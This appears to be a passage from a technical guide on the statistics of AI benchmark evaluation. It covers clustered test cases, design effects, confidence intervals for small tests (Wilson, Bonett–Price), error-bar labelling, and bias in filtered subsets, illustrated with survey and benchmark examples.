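Even when ρ is large, a correction is needed only if a new test would contain different clusters. In a third experiment, Qiu grouped the problems of MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, by subject and difficulty. When the mix of these groups changed from draw to draw, the scores varied widely, and the design effect predicted the spread fairly well. Ordinary intervals contained the true value 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix.

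The most extreme published figure comes from *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance. It includes 5,180 questions of one type generated from 118 expert-written rules, or about 44 per rule. The paper reports an average intraclass correlation of 0.896, a design effect of about 40 and an effective sample of about 130 questions.

That estimate is probably too low. With a correlation near 0.9, a model would get nearly every rule either entirely right or entirely wrong, but this happened for only 7.3% of rule-model combinations. The reported spread of accuracy between rules fits a correlation nearer 0.2. The intervals that De Silva and colleagues calculated with rules as the unit are 3.2 times as wide as the ordinary ones, which implies a design effect of about 10 and an effective sample of about 500, still only a tenth of the apparent sample.

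Using rules instead of questions as the unit weakened the evidence for the leaderboard's ranking. Ratings based on head-to-head comparisons put Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of the two closest models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its confidence interval lay entirely above that of GPT-5.4 and only just overlapped that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these intervals came from resampling questions instead of rules. In a paired test of the top two models, the p-value was 0.15 with questions as the unit and 0.51 with rules. With rules as the unit, no two of the four closest leading models differed significantly.

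Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for clustering, using Anthropic models on three tests. The last column below divides the number of questions by the square of the ratio of clustered to ordinary standard errors.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Clustered ÷ ordinary standard error | Implied effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
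| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,890 |

RACE-H is barely a third of the size of DROP but gives nearly three times as much information, at least for these models.

### Pairs that are related by construction

MGSM has 250 problems, each in ten languages, so each problem supplies ten related test cases. Preference data can also contain related test cases. If an annotator ranks four answers A, B, C and D from best to worst, and the dataset records every pair that the ranking implies (AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD), the test has six preference pairs from one ranking. If the annotator misjudged A, up to three of the six labels are wrong together.

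A reward model's errors are related too. A model that orders the four answers at random gets any one pair right with probability 1/2. It gets both AB and AC right whenever it puts A first among those three answers, which has probability 1/3, compared with 1/4 if the pairs were independent. Other combinations are negatively correlated, such as AB and BC, which it gets both right with probability only 1/6. Over all 15 combinations of two pairs, the average correlation is 4/45, or about 0.09. The design effect is then 1 + 5 × 0.09 = 1.44, so the six pairs provide about as much information as 4.2 independent ones.

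With 100 rankings, the 600 pairs give about as much precision as 415 independent pairs. Real data will usually give less, because answers are easier to tell apart for some prompts than for others. If that raises the correlation between pairs from the same ranking to 0.5, the six pairs in each ranking give only as much precision as 1.7 independent pairs.

Researchers often show each pair to an AI judge twice, with the answers in opposite orders, because judges can favour one position. If the judge gives the same verdict both times for every pair, the two scores have a correlation of 1, and 800 verdicts on 400 pairs contain only as much information as 400. A judge that always prefers the first answer gives each method one win per pair, so the win rate is exactly 50% with no variance, but only because the judge ignored the answers' content. Scoring both orders is a good way to remove position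 bias, and the analyst can avoid double counting by averaging the two verdicts into one score per pair.

Repeated answers to one prompt are also correlated. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 2,400 answers by giving 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, which gives a design effect of 5.9 and an effective sample size of 407. Repeated ratings can be even more redundant. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of one item by the same model on a benchmark called VerifyBench provided as much information as one to two independent ratings.

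### New users and new prompts

When a paper makes a claim about people in general, both the users and the prompts in its test are samples, and each adds its own sampling error.

Psychologists have debated a similar question about the words used in experiments. An experimenter might test whether people recognise one kind of word faster than another, with 50 participants and 20 words of each kind. The usual analysis treated the participants as a sample and the words as fixed. Herbert Clark objected in 1973 that this supports a conclusion about new participants reading the same words, whereas the published claims were about the language. If a few of the chosen words happened to be easy, every participant would read them quickly, and adding participants would make the result look more certain without correcting for the choice of words. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) add that no list could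 include every possible sentence, so the materials have to be a sample.

The arithmetic is simple when every user judges every prompt. With U users and P prompts, the variance of the average difference between two methods is

σ_u²/U + σ_p²/P + σ_e²/(UP)

where σ_u² is the variance between users, σ_p² the variance between prompts, and σ_e² the rest. Suppose that 100 users judge the same 20 prompts, and that users and prompts each account for 10% of the variance. The 2,000 judgments are worth about 156 independent ones. Doubling the number of users raises this to about 175, while doubling the number of prompts raises it to about 270. However many users take part, the error from having only 20 prompts remains.

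An analyst who clusters these data by user alone will miss the largest part of the error, because the prompt effects are the same for all users and don't show up as differences between them. The analyst would get an effective sample of about 710 and a standard error less than half the correct size. Testing at the 5% level, they would then find a significant difference between two equally good methods about 36% of the time. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, Forster and Dickinson simulated tests that allowed for participants alone or for words alone, and found that the false-positive rate in extreme cases was at least ten times the intended one.

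If all users write their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena, each prompt belongs to one user, so clustering by user also accounts for the grouping by prompt. If many users judge the same prompts, the analysis must allow for both groupings. According to *Sign-Flipping Score Tests for Fixed Effects in Multivariate Clustered Data* (2026), when the effect under test varies across both users and prompts, neither can be safely treated as fixed, and the analyst needs a method for two-way clustering.

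If a company only wants to know which method serves its present customers better, and has tested the methods on all of those customers, its result has no sampling error from users. Anglin makes the same distinction for text classifiers, based on whether people outside the dataset will ever use the system. If they will, the researcher should also keep each person's texts together when splitting the data into training and test sets, because a model can learn the habits of individuals.

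### Remedies, and what happens with few clusters

The simplest remedy is to average the differences for each user and test those averages, so the sample size is the number of users. De Silva and colleagues did the same for rules. Averaging by user gives every user equal weight, whether they contributed two cases or fifty, which may not be what the claim is about.

A clustered standard error keeps the original average and needs no separate estimate of ρ. Miller gives the formula for paired differences, where d is the difference on one case and d̄ is the average:

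SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_users ( Σ_cases (d − d̄) )² )

The analyst adds up each user's deviations from d̄, squares each total, and sums the squares. In the 400-case example, d̄ is 0.05. If A wins twice for a user and the methods tie twice, the deviations add up to 1.8, so this user contributes 3.24 to the sum. Squaring the four deviations separately would give 1.81. A user with one win for each method and two ties contributes 0.04 instead of 2.01. The standard error therefore grows if most users lean consistently toward one method or the other, and it can shrink if most users have mixed results.

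This standard error tends to be too small when there are few clusters, as shown in the statistical literature that Qiu reviews. Replacing the multiplier 1.96 with the larger value from the t distribution, which is 2.26 for ten users, partly corrects this. In Anglin's simulations with 20 people and about 30 texts each, intervals based on the effective sample size contained the true value 93.0% of the time without this adjustment and 94.7% with it. Intervals that ignored the clustering did so only about 65% of the time. For groups of questions about one passage, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends clustered standard errors with a small-sample correction, citing simulations in which they did better than bootstrapping.

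For right-or-wrong scores, putting an effective sample size into a formula for simple proportions is only an approximation, as *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) points out.

The cluster bootstrap draws whole users at random, with repeats, and keeps all their cases. It works for any kind of score, but when there are few clusters its intervals miss the true value far too often. On GSM-Symbolic, the intervals covered the true value 97% of the time with 50 templates and 85% with ten. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one. With a single repository every resample is the same, so the interval has no width. A variant, the hierarchical bootstrap, also redraws the cases within each user. In Anglin's simulations it was more accurate than the cluster bootstrap when people contributed about 30 texts each,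 but its intervals were too wide when they contributed about three.

Hierarchical models estimate user and prompt effects directly, so they can handle both groupings in one analysis, but they are easy to specify wrongly. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) reports that the hierarchical model in its earlier draft had an effect for each category of question but none for each question. Every language model had answered every question, so the question effects were needed to pair the answers, and leaving them out gave wrong standard errors. The paper suggests comparing the standard error of the difference with the unpaired one. If they are close even though the grouping explains a fair amount of variance, the hierarchical model probably lacks the term that pairs the answers.

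When test cases come from only a few users, a hierarchical model has little data for estimating the variance between users, so the result depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

Many benchmarks don't label their clusters. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, infer them from the similarity of the prompts' wording. On four sets of prompts for attacking language models, they found that the usual count overstates the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Their hierarchical model predicted held-out results better than models without clusters did, but its intervals are often narrower than the ordinary ones. For one model and one attack, the ordinary interval for the success rate ran from 22% to 40%, while theirs ran from 24% to 28%. This is probably because their model averages over the clusters in the benchmark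 and doesn't allow for a new test having different ones. Such an interval can be right for the existing prompts but much too narrow for a claim about attacks of that kind.

None of these methods can recover the variance between sources from a test with only one or two sources. Qiu instead takes ρ from other data, such as a pilot or the published results of earlier systems, and widens the ordinary interval by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ). This brought coverage on the tests with several problems per source to between 93% and 98% for GSM-Symbolic and to 94% or 95% for SWE-bench Verified, even with a single repository.

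For SWE-bench Verified, results from three earlier systems were nearly as useful for planning as results from ten. GSM-Symbolic needed a pilot with at least 15 source questions. With only six, the error in the predicted spread ranged from −38% to +20%. Such a pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 in the test itself, so it is worthwhile only if researchers reuse the estimate. They also have to assume that the new system resembles the old ones, but ρ ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.07 across systems on SWE-bench Verified. The method failed when the score was the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, with coverage of 76% on ten templates.

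### When the correction is negligible

Correcting for clusters makes almost no difference when nearly every cluster has one member. Lee checked this for pairs of chatbots with at least 200 votes on Chatbot Arena. Over 99.9% of the prompts for a given pair had a single vote, and dropping the repeats changed no pair's win rate by more than 0.1 points. Lee grouped votes by prompt, not by voter, so votes from the same person could still be related. But in the Chatbot Arena release with 33,000 conversations, users averaged about 2.5 conversations each over all pairs of chatbots, so only a few very active voters could affect the results much.

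How researchers drew the cases also matters. When Anglin simulated drawing people first and then about three texts from each, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true value about 92% of the time. When Anglin instead drew 1,200 texts at random from the whole population, about 2.6 per person, ordinary intervals contained it the full 95% of the time at every correlation tested, because each text was an independent draw regardless of who wrote it. A random subset of a large benchmark therefore needs no correction if the claim is about that benchmark, but does if the claim is about new users or sources.

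Sometimes the usual correction even goes in the wrong direction. In *Who Gets Named*, all four models answered every prompt, so a prompt that rarely leads to names lowers all four scores, and this effect cancels out when the models are compared. Multiplying the variance by 5.9 would be right for comparing groups of prompts but wrong for comparing the models, because that comparison depends on the correlation in the paired differences.

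Even when that correlation is tiny, it can matter if the clusters are large. In Kotawala's MMLU-Pro study, which treated subjects as clusters, the median correlation was 0.001. Each subject has about 860 questions, so even this correlation gave a design effect of 1.9. For one pair of models, whose gap came mostly from particular subjects, the design effect was 31.5.

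## Which confidence intervals can be trusted on small tests?

The Wilson interval is a good default for a single right-or-wrong score on a small test, and the Bonett–Price interval is a good default for a paired difference. The usual interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is often too narrow with fewer than a few hundred cases. For a single score, it has zero width when a model gets every case right or every case wrong.

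### Zero failures in 100 trials

Suppose a model answers 100 harmful requests and none of the answers is harmful. The observed failure rate is 0%, so the usual formula gives

SE = √( 0 × 1 / 100 ) = 0

and a 95% interval from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, 100 trials have proved that the model never fails.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 3% and n = 100, that is 4.8%, so a model that fails three times in a hundred would still get a perfect result about one time in 20. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit for the failure rate:

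(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975 and describes its use in drug regulation for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. The rule also works for subgroups. If 50 of the 100 requests were about weapons, the upper limit for those is 6%.

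The 3% figure is a one-sided upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may be far lower. A two-sided 95% interval for the same data ends slightly higher, at 3.6% or 3.7% by most of the methods below.

### Coverage

For a single score, anyone can calculate a method's exact coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true value. A model with a true accuracy of 95% gets every question right on a 20-question test 36% of the time, and the usual interval then has zero width and misses the true value. The interval also misses in the rare cases where the model does very badly, so its coverage is 64%.

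The problem is that the formula estimates the standard error from the observed score. When luck pushes a model's score closer to 100%, the estimated standard error shrinks, so the interval is narrowest when the score is most inflated. The interval can also include impossible values. With 20 questions, any score above 84% but below 100% gives an upper limit above 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues simulated 80,000 small evaluations to measure how often confidence intervals contain the true accuracy. For each of 100 true accuracies drawn at random between 0 and 1, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. With 100 independent questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. Coverage was lower on smaller tests, and bootstrap intervals also fell short. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the intended coverage even on the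 smallest tests.

The Bayesian intervals did well partly because of how the simulation was set up. A Bayesian method starts from an assumption about which accuracies are likely, and here that assumption was the same even spread that the simulation used, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues also ran simulations with accuracies fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, and saw much the same pattern.

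They then simulated questions in groups, such as several questions about one passage, where each group had its own accuracy. Neither the usual interval nor one with clustered standard errors had the right coverage on small tests, and Wilson intervals that ignored the groups failed too. Only a Bayesian model with group effects had the right coverage at every sample size. The paper plots these results without giving percentages. Again, the model matched the process that generated the data. The grouping was also strong, as the intraclass correlation works out at about 0.6 on average, which is nearer to Qiu's mathematics templates (0.74) than to the code repositories (0.03).

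### The Wilson interval and its alternatives

The Wilson interval avoids estimating the standard error from the observed score. For each possible true rate p, it uses the standard error that p itself would imply, and it keeps every p that lies within 1.96 of those standard errors of the observed score p̂:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √( p(1 − p) / n ), with z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in p, whose two solutions are the ends of the interval:

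( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The Wilson interval is centred on the score the test would give after adding about two successes and two failures to the data. This pulls the centre toward 50%, strongly on a small test and hardly at all on a large one. For zero failures in 100 trials, the interval for the failure rate runs from 0% to 3.7%. Anglin gives the example of a classifier that finds 88% of 30 relevant texts, where the usual interval runs from 76.3% to 99.6% and Wilson's from 71.9% to 95.5%. The Agresti–Coull interval simplifies Wilson's by adding exactly two successes and two failures and then applying the usual formula.

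The Clopper–Pearson interval contains every true rate that an exact binomial test would not reject. Its coverage is never below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval, also called a credible interval, combines the data with a prior, which is a starting assumption about the true rate, and takes the middle 95% of the resulting probability distribution. If the prior is reasonable, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying in this range. People often mistakenly interpret ordinary confidence intervals the same way. A uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely and in effect adds one success and one failure to the data. The Jeffreys interval uses a prior that gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, and adds only half a success and half a failure.

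The choice of interval matters most when there are very few trials. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends Wilson intervals for AI agents that attempt each task only a few times. If an agent's true success rate is 90% and it makes three attempts, all three succeed 73% of the time, and the usual interval then shrinks to exactly 100%, which misses the true rate. Over all possible outcomes, the usual interval contains the true rate only 24% of the time, compared with 97% for Wilson's.

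### The evalstats comparison

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents the software package evalstats and the simulations behind its default methods. For single right-or-wrong scores, the synthetic data had 12 true pass rates between 2% and 98%. For the real data, Arawjo drew small samples from large sets of benchmark results and treated the score on the full set as the true score. Most of the tests had between 15 and 100 cases.

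| 95% interval | Average coverage, synthetic | Worst case, synthetic | Coverage at 15 cases, synthetic | Average width in points, synthetic | Average coverage, real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 82.6% | 16.6% | 69.1% | 18.2 | 90.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% | 69.4% | 18.3 | 91.0% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% | 95.6% | 20.9 | 95.8% |
| Jeffreys | 95.6% | 89.0% | 96.3% | 20.2 | 95.6% |
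| Bayesian, uniform prior | 94.9% | 81.0% | 96.7% | 20.9 | 95.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 97.6% | 95.0% | 98.6% | 23.0 | 97.5% |

Wilson and Jeffreys intervals perform about equally well. Arawjo recommends Wilson only because the package generally uses non-Bayesian methods. Clopper–Pearson is a sensible choice for someone who would rather have an interval too wide than risk one too narrow.

The usual interval looks worse on the synthetic data partly because so many of the pass rates were close to 0% or 100%. With 100 cases, it covered the truth 91.3% of the time on synthetic data and 94.9% on real data, almost exactly the intended 95%. With 15 cases, its coverage on real data fell to 84.9%. The usual interval is therefore reasonably accurate for a score of 60% on 100 independent cases, but it considerably overstates the precision of a score of 95% on 20 cases.

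When scores are ratings from 1 to 5 rather than right or wrong, the usual interval with a multiplier from the t distribution contained the true value 94.7% of the time.

### Paired differences

Wilson's formula is for one score. For the difference between two methods on the same cases, Arawjo recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which adds one imaginary case that only A gets right and one that only B gets right. If A alone is right on a cases and B alone on b cases, let

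p_A = (a + 1)/(n + 2) and p_B = (b + 1)/(n + 2)

The interval is then

p_A − p_B ± 1.96 √( ( p_A + p_B − (p_A − p_B)² ) / (n + 2) )

Suppose two methods answer the same 20 questions. A gets four right that B gets wrong, and B gets none right that A gets wrong. The usual paired interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 2.5 to 37.5 points, which excludes zero, even though McNemar's exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. The Bonett–Price interval runs from −2.3 to 38.6 points and includes zero, consistent with the test. In the earlier example with 400 cases, where A wins 50 disagreements and B wins 30, both intervals run from 0.6 to 9.4 points.

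In Arawjo's synthetic comparisons, the Bonett–Price interval covered the true difference 97.9% of the time on average and 91.7% in the worst case. For the paired Bayesian method of Bowyer and colleagues, the figures were 97.4% and 89.0%. That method gets worse beyond about 125 cases, probably because it relies on 10,000 random guesses at the true values, and fewer of them fit the data as the data become more informative.

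Bootstrap intervals contained the true difference only 78.1% of the time in a stress test with many very lopsided comparisons, including some in which one method won nearly every disagreement. Arawjo advises against using the bootstrap with fewer than 100 cases. On real data, the bootstrap's coverage was 83.0% with 15 cases and 95.5% with 100, which is consistent with Kotawala's finding that it works well with 500.

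### Grouped cases

A Wilson interval is still too narrow if it treats related cases as independent. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are near 0 or 1. Its repeated trials share prompts and games, so it also calculates intervals by resampling whole groups of trials. For the four individual models, the resampled intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals, which implies a design effect of about 17. The paper's charts show whichever interval is wider.

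For a single score on grouped data, Anglin puts an adjusted effective sample size into Wilson's formula in place of n:

n* = n_eff × (1.96 / t)²

Here t is the multiplier from the t distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of groups minus one. Suppose a model is right on 90% of 100 cases, five from each of 20 users, with an intraclass correlation of 0.1. The effective sample size is 71, and the adjustment for having only 20 users lowers it to 63. The Wilson interval widens from 82.6%–94.5% to 80.1%–95.3%. In Anglin's simulations, the usual interval contained the true value less often than its confidence level, even after the same adjustment.

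Hierarchical Bayesian models are the main alternative, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built HiBayES, a framework for fitting them to evaluation data. The Bonett–Price interval also assumes independent cases, so user averages or clustered standard errors are better for paired differences on grouped data.

### What do the error bars show?

Even when a confidence interval is calculated well, a chart can mislead readers by showing something else. Many charts of AI results instead have bars that extend one standard error either way. Arawjo points out in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that such a bar covers the true value only about 68% of the time, but readers tend to assume it almost certainly does.

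The mistake is worst when readers compare two bars. If two one-standard-error bars of equal length just touch and the samples are independent, the p-value for the difference is 0.16, compared with about 0.006 for two 95% intervals. Readers who take a gap between bars as proof of a difference will therefore be convinced much too easily by one-standard-error bars.

Unlabelled error bars are worse still, because readers can't convert them. A bar of 2.5 points either way around a score of 50% could be a standard error from 400 cases or a 95% interval from about 1,540. Arawjo found that Scale AI published unlabelled ranges, and that Anthropic described some bars as coming from "bootstrap sampling within problems" without saying whether they were standard errors or confidence intervals. If the bootstrap resampled only the answers within each problem, those bars would also leave out the noise from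 the choice of problems. Among developers and evaluators, Arawjo found only METR, an evaluation organisation, using clearly labelled 95% intervals.

Readers can double a standard-error bar to get an approximate 95% interval, but this doesn't work for a perfect score on a small test, because the standard error is then zero.

### When the simple interval is good enough

Bowyer and colleagues agree that the usual interval works well with thousands of independent cases. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, the usual interval runs from 88.1% to 91.9% and Wilson's from 88.0% to 91.7%. Using the simpler formula is therefore not a good reason to dismiss a large evaluation.

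The usual interval needs enough of both outcomes as well as enough cases. With no failures in 5,000 cases, it has zero width, and with two failures in 10,000, its lower limit is below zero. Bowyer and colleagues therefore decline to name a sample size above which the usual interval is always safe. They recommend using the better methods at every sample size, since these are about as easy to calculate and perform no worse on large samples.

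## When can a subset stand for the whole dataset?

A random subset can stand for the whole dataset within a margin of error that is easy to calculate, but a subset filtered by a rule can give a badly wrong score however large it is. Algorithms can pick small subsets that predict the full score better than random ones, but this advantage mostly disappears once the subsets reach about 250 cases, and it shrinks when the new model is stronger than the models the algorithm learned from.

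### Random subsets

Suppose a benchmark has 3,716 cases and researchers score a random 400 of them. For a score near 50%, the usual formula gives a standard error of 2.5 points and a 95% half-width of 4.9. But that formula assumes an endless supply of cases. Here the supply is finite, and the researchers have already seen 11% of it, so only the other 89% is uncertain. The finite-population correction allows for this. With n cases drawn from N,

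SE = √( p(1 − p) / n ) × √( (N − n) / (N − 1) )

which lowers the standard error to 2.4 points and the half-width to 4.6. The correction is small unless the subset is a large share of the benchmark. Scoring half of the cases narrows the interval by 29%, and scoring all of them reduces it to nothing.

Results from a real benchmark follow the formula closely. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared scores on random subsets of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, with scores on the full test. The average error was 8.33 points with 2% of the questions, 2.35 with 20% and 1.17 with 50%. According to the formula, the error with 2% should be 7 times the error with 50%, and the error with 20% should be twice the error with 50%. The measured ratios are 7.1 and 2.0. Without the correction, the formula gives 1.6 for the second ratio.

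The narrower interval applies only to accuracy on those 3,716 cases, which NIST calls benchmark accuracy. A claim about accuracy on new users or new prompts, which NIST calls generalized accuracy, still needs the ordinary 4.9 points.

Even for the benchmark alone, a half-width of 4.6 is slightly too small if the goal is to estimate a model's average performance over repeated runs, because the correction doesn't apply to the randomness in the model's answers. In Miller's toy case, where that randomness makes up two thirds of the variance, the half-width falls only to 4.8.

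The formula also requires a random sample. The first 400 rows of a file don't qualify, since many datasets are sorted by source or topic. If a team publishes one fixed random subset, all later papers that use it share the same sampling error, so agreement between them doesn't make the subset more representative.

### What a filter does to a score

OR-Bench's hard subset contains 1,000 prompts drawn at random from those that several large models had refused. The random draw adds a small, known error, while choosing only refused prompts raises the refusal rate by design.

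Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an identity that shows how large the error from a filter can be. Give every case in the full dataset a number R, which is 1 if the case is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and let G be the case's score. The average of R is f, the share of cases in the subset. The subset's score is the average of R × G divided by f, and subtracting the full score leaves

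subset score − full score = Cov(R, G) / f

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)). Hence

subset score − full score = ρ × √( (1 − f) / f ) × σ

Here ρ is the correlation between a case's inclusion in the subset and its score (not the intraclass correlation of the earlier sections), and σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The middle term depends on the share of the dataset left out. The error is zero if the subset includes every case, if all cases have the same score, or if inclusion is uncorrelated with the score. Because the identity is algebraic, it holds for any subset, however it was chosen, as long as the recorded scores are accurate.

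In a random draw, ρ is rarely exactly zero, but its typical size is 1/√(N − 1). Substituting this into the identity gives the standard error with the finite-population correction. If a filter selects the subset instead, ρ can be much larger.

Suppose a model refuses 10% of the prompts in a benchmark of 10,000, so that σ is 0.3. A filter keeps 1,000 prompts, and inclusion correlates with refusal at 0.1. The error is 0.1 × 3 × 0.3, or 9 percentage points, so the model refuses 19% of the subset. The usual 95% interval runs from 16.6% to 21.4%, well above the true 10%. A random subset of 1,000 would have had a standard error of 0.9 points.

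Meng also converts this error into a sample size. A random sample would have the same typical error if its size were about

n_eff ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1/ρ²

For the filtered 1,000 prompts, that is 11.

The identity also applies to comparisons between two methods, with G as the difference between them on each case and ρ as the correlation between inclusion and that difference. If a filter makes the prompts harder for both methods by the same amount, the effect cancels. It doesn't cancel if the filter used the results of one of the methods, and a researcher who picks the cases after seeing the results can produce almost any gap. A model in the group that selected OR-Bench's hard prompts will tend to look worse on them than a model outside the group, even if both refuse equally often on the full 80,000 prompts.

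A filtered subset doesn't need to represent the whole dataset if the claim is only about the filtered cases. PersonalRewardBench's filters keep pairs that AI judges disagree about, so the benchmark suits a claim about questions of taste but not one about ordinary chatbot use.

Nobody can estimate ρ from the subset alone, because every case in it was included (R = 1). Meng could calculate it for an election only after the votes were counted. Benchmark makers still have the cases they left out, so they can run a few inexpensive models on both the subset and the full set and report the differences, though a filter may affect other models differently.

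### Huge surveys worth a handful of random answers

The best-known applications of the identity come from surveys, where people decide whether to answer. Meng compared a large online survey with the results of the 2016 US presidential election, state by state, and found a correlation of about −0.005 between answering and voting for Donald Trump. Meng then imagined pooling all the late polls, which might have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the pooled poll would have been about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

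In a tied race, a correlation of only −0.005 between voting for Trump and answering the poll would mean that 95 of every 10,000 Trump voters answered, compared with 105 of every 10,000 other voters. The poll would then put Trump at 47.5% instead of 50%. With 2.3 million answers, the nominal margin of error is less than a tenth of a point, so the poll would miss the truth by about 76 standard errors. Meng warns that more data makes us more confident in such mistaken estimates.

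The pattern seems to have persisted in 2024. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeated the analysis for that year's election and found an average correlation of −0.0044 for Trump among all respondents, and −0.0030 after correcting for who actually voted.

Such tiny correlations cause large errors because the population is so large. For a fixed ρ, the error measured in random-sampling standard errors grows with √N. If 1,000 test prompts have to represent a billion chatbot requests, a correlation of only 0.0001 shifts a score near 50% by 5 points. A benchmark of 3,716 cases is a much smaller population. A random draw from it typically has a ρ of about 0.016, so a filter with a ρ of 0.005 would make no noticeable difference. Benchmark filters distort scores when they select on something closely related to the score, such as difficulty.

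In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) checked three surveys of US adults against government counts of first COVID-19 vaccine doses between January and May 2021.

| Survey | Answers per round | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | about 250,000 | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | about 75,000 | 14 points |
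| Axios–Ipsos | about 1,000 | 4 points |

In April, a week of responses to the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people. The small Axios–Ipsos survey recruited from a random sample of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to people who had none. Its 95% intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

The usual remedy is to give more weight to groups that the sample underrepresents, but this corrects only for the traits used to set the weights. The Facebook survey didn't weight by education, and it underrepresented people without a college degree, who were less likely to be vaccinated, by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census survey did weight by education and race, but its estimate of vaccination was still 14 percentage points too high. Similarly, reweighting a filtered benchmark by topic won't help if the filter selected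 items by difficulty within topics.

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the official figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* found that 29 of 34 surveys in Germany differed significantly from the official vaccination rate, with a median error of 9.8 points. The Axios–Ipsos survey was more accurate because of how it recruited people.

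A critical reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), accepts that a large sample does not remove bias but argues that no single number can show whether a survey is suitable for every purpose, such as following trends. This is fair because ρ describes one quantity at one time. The Facebook survey overstated both the level of vaccination and its growth. Its ranking of the states agreed poorly with the official one in March (a rank correlation of 0.31) and much better in May (0.78), even though its estimates of the level were at least as far off in May. A biased subset can therefore still rank things correctly, but researchers have to check that it does.

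### Two kinds of effective sample size

The effective sample size in the earlier sections accounts only for variance, which both related cases and unequal weights can increase. Meng's version also accounts for bias. In the Facebook survey, the weights produced a design effect of 1.4 to 1.5, which reduces the effective sample size of a week's 250,000 answers to about 170,000. When bias is included, the effective sample size is below 10.

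When bias dominates, the bias-based figure is simply

n_eff ≈ σ² / bias²

For a score near 50%, a bias of 5 points adds as much error as random sampling does in a test of 100 cases, and a bias of 2 points adds as much as it does in a test of 625. Collecting more cases through the same filter increases the variance-based figure, but the bias stays about the same, and so does the bias-based figure.

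The two kinds of effective sample size also call for different remedies. An analyst can put a variance-based effective sample size into the formula for a confidence interval, and the wider interval will have about the right coverage. If the subset is biased, the interval is centred on the wrong value, and the analyst needs outside information to know how far to move it. A paper should therefore specify which kind of effective sample size it reports. A design effect of 1.1 shows that the cases are nearly independent, but not that they represent any larger set of cases.

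### The same test with 50 and 1,500 cases

*WordPolo* (McDonald and Emami, 2026) runs the same test on a small and a large set of puzzles. A model has 100 guesses to find a secret word and learns after each guess how close it was in meaning. Four models played all 1,500 puzzles. The paper also uses a set of 50 to include human players and slower reasoning models.

| Model | Solved, 50 puzzles | 95% interval (Wilson) | Solved, 1,500 puzzles |
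|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 29–56% | 35% |
| Qwen 3, reasoning off | 36% | 24–50% | 18% |
| Llama 4 | 16% | 8–29% | 16% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6% | 2–16% | 4% |

Three of the four models' scores on the large set fall within the intervals from the small one. Qwen's score halved, falling well below its interval. If Qwen's true rate is 18%, it would solve 18 or more of 50 randomly chosen puzzles only about once in 500 tries. Even with four models, the probability that at least one would show such aOne-off result by chance is below 1 in 100.

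McDonald and Emami picked the 50 puzzles by hand, however, with ten each for people, organisms, places, objects and abstract concepts. The full set came from the archive of an online game and a crossword dataset. The hand-picking probably explains part of the drop. Meng's ρ is typically 0.03 for a random draw of any size from 1,500 puzzles. The subset was badly wrong for Qwen, where ρ was about 0.09, but accurate for Llama 4, where it was close to zero.

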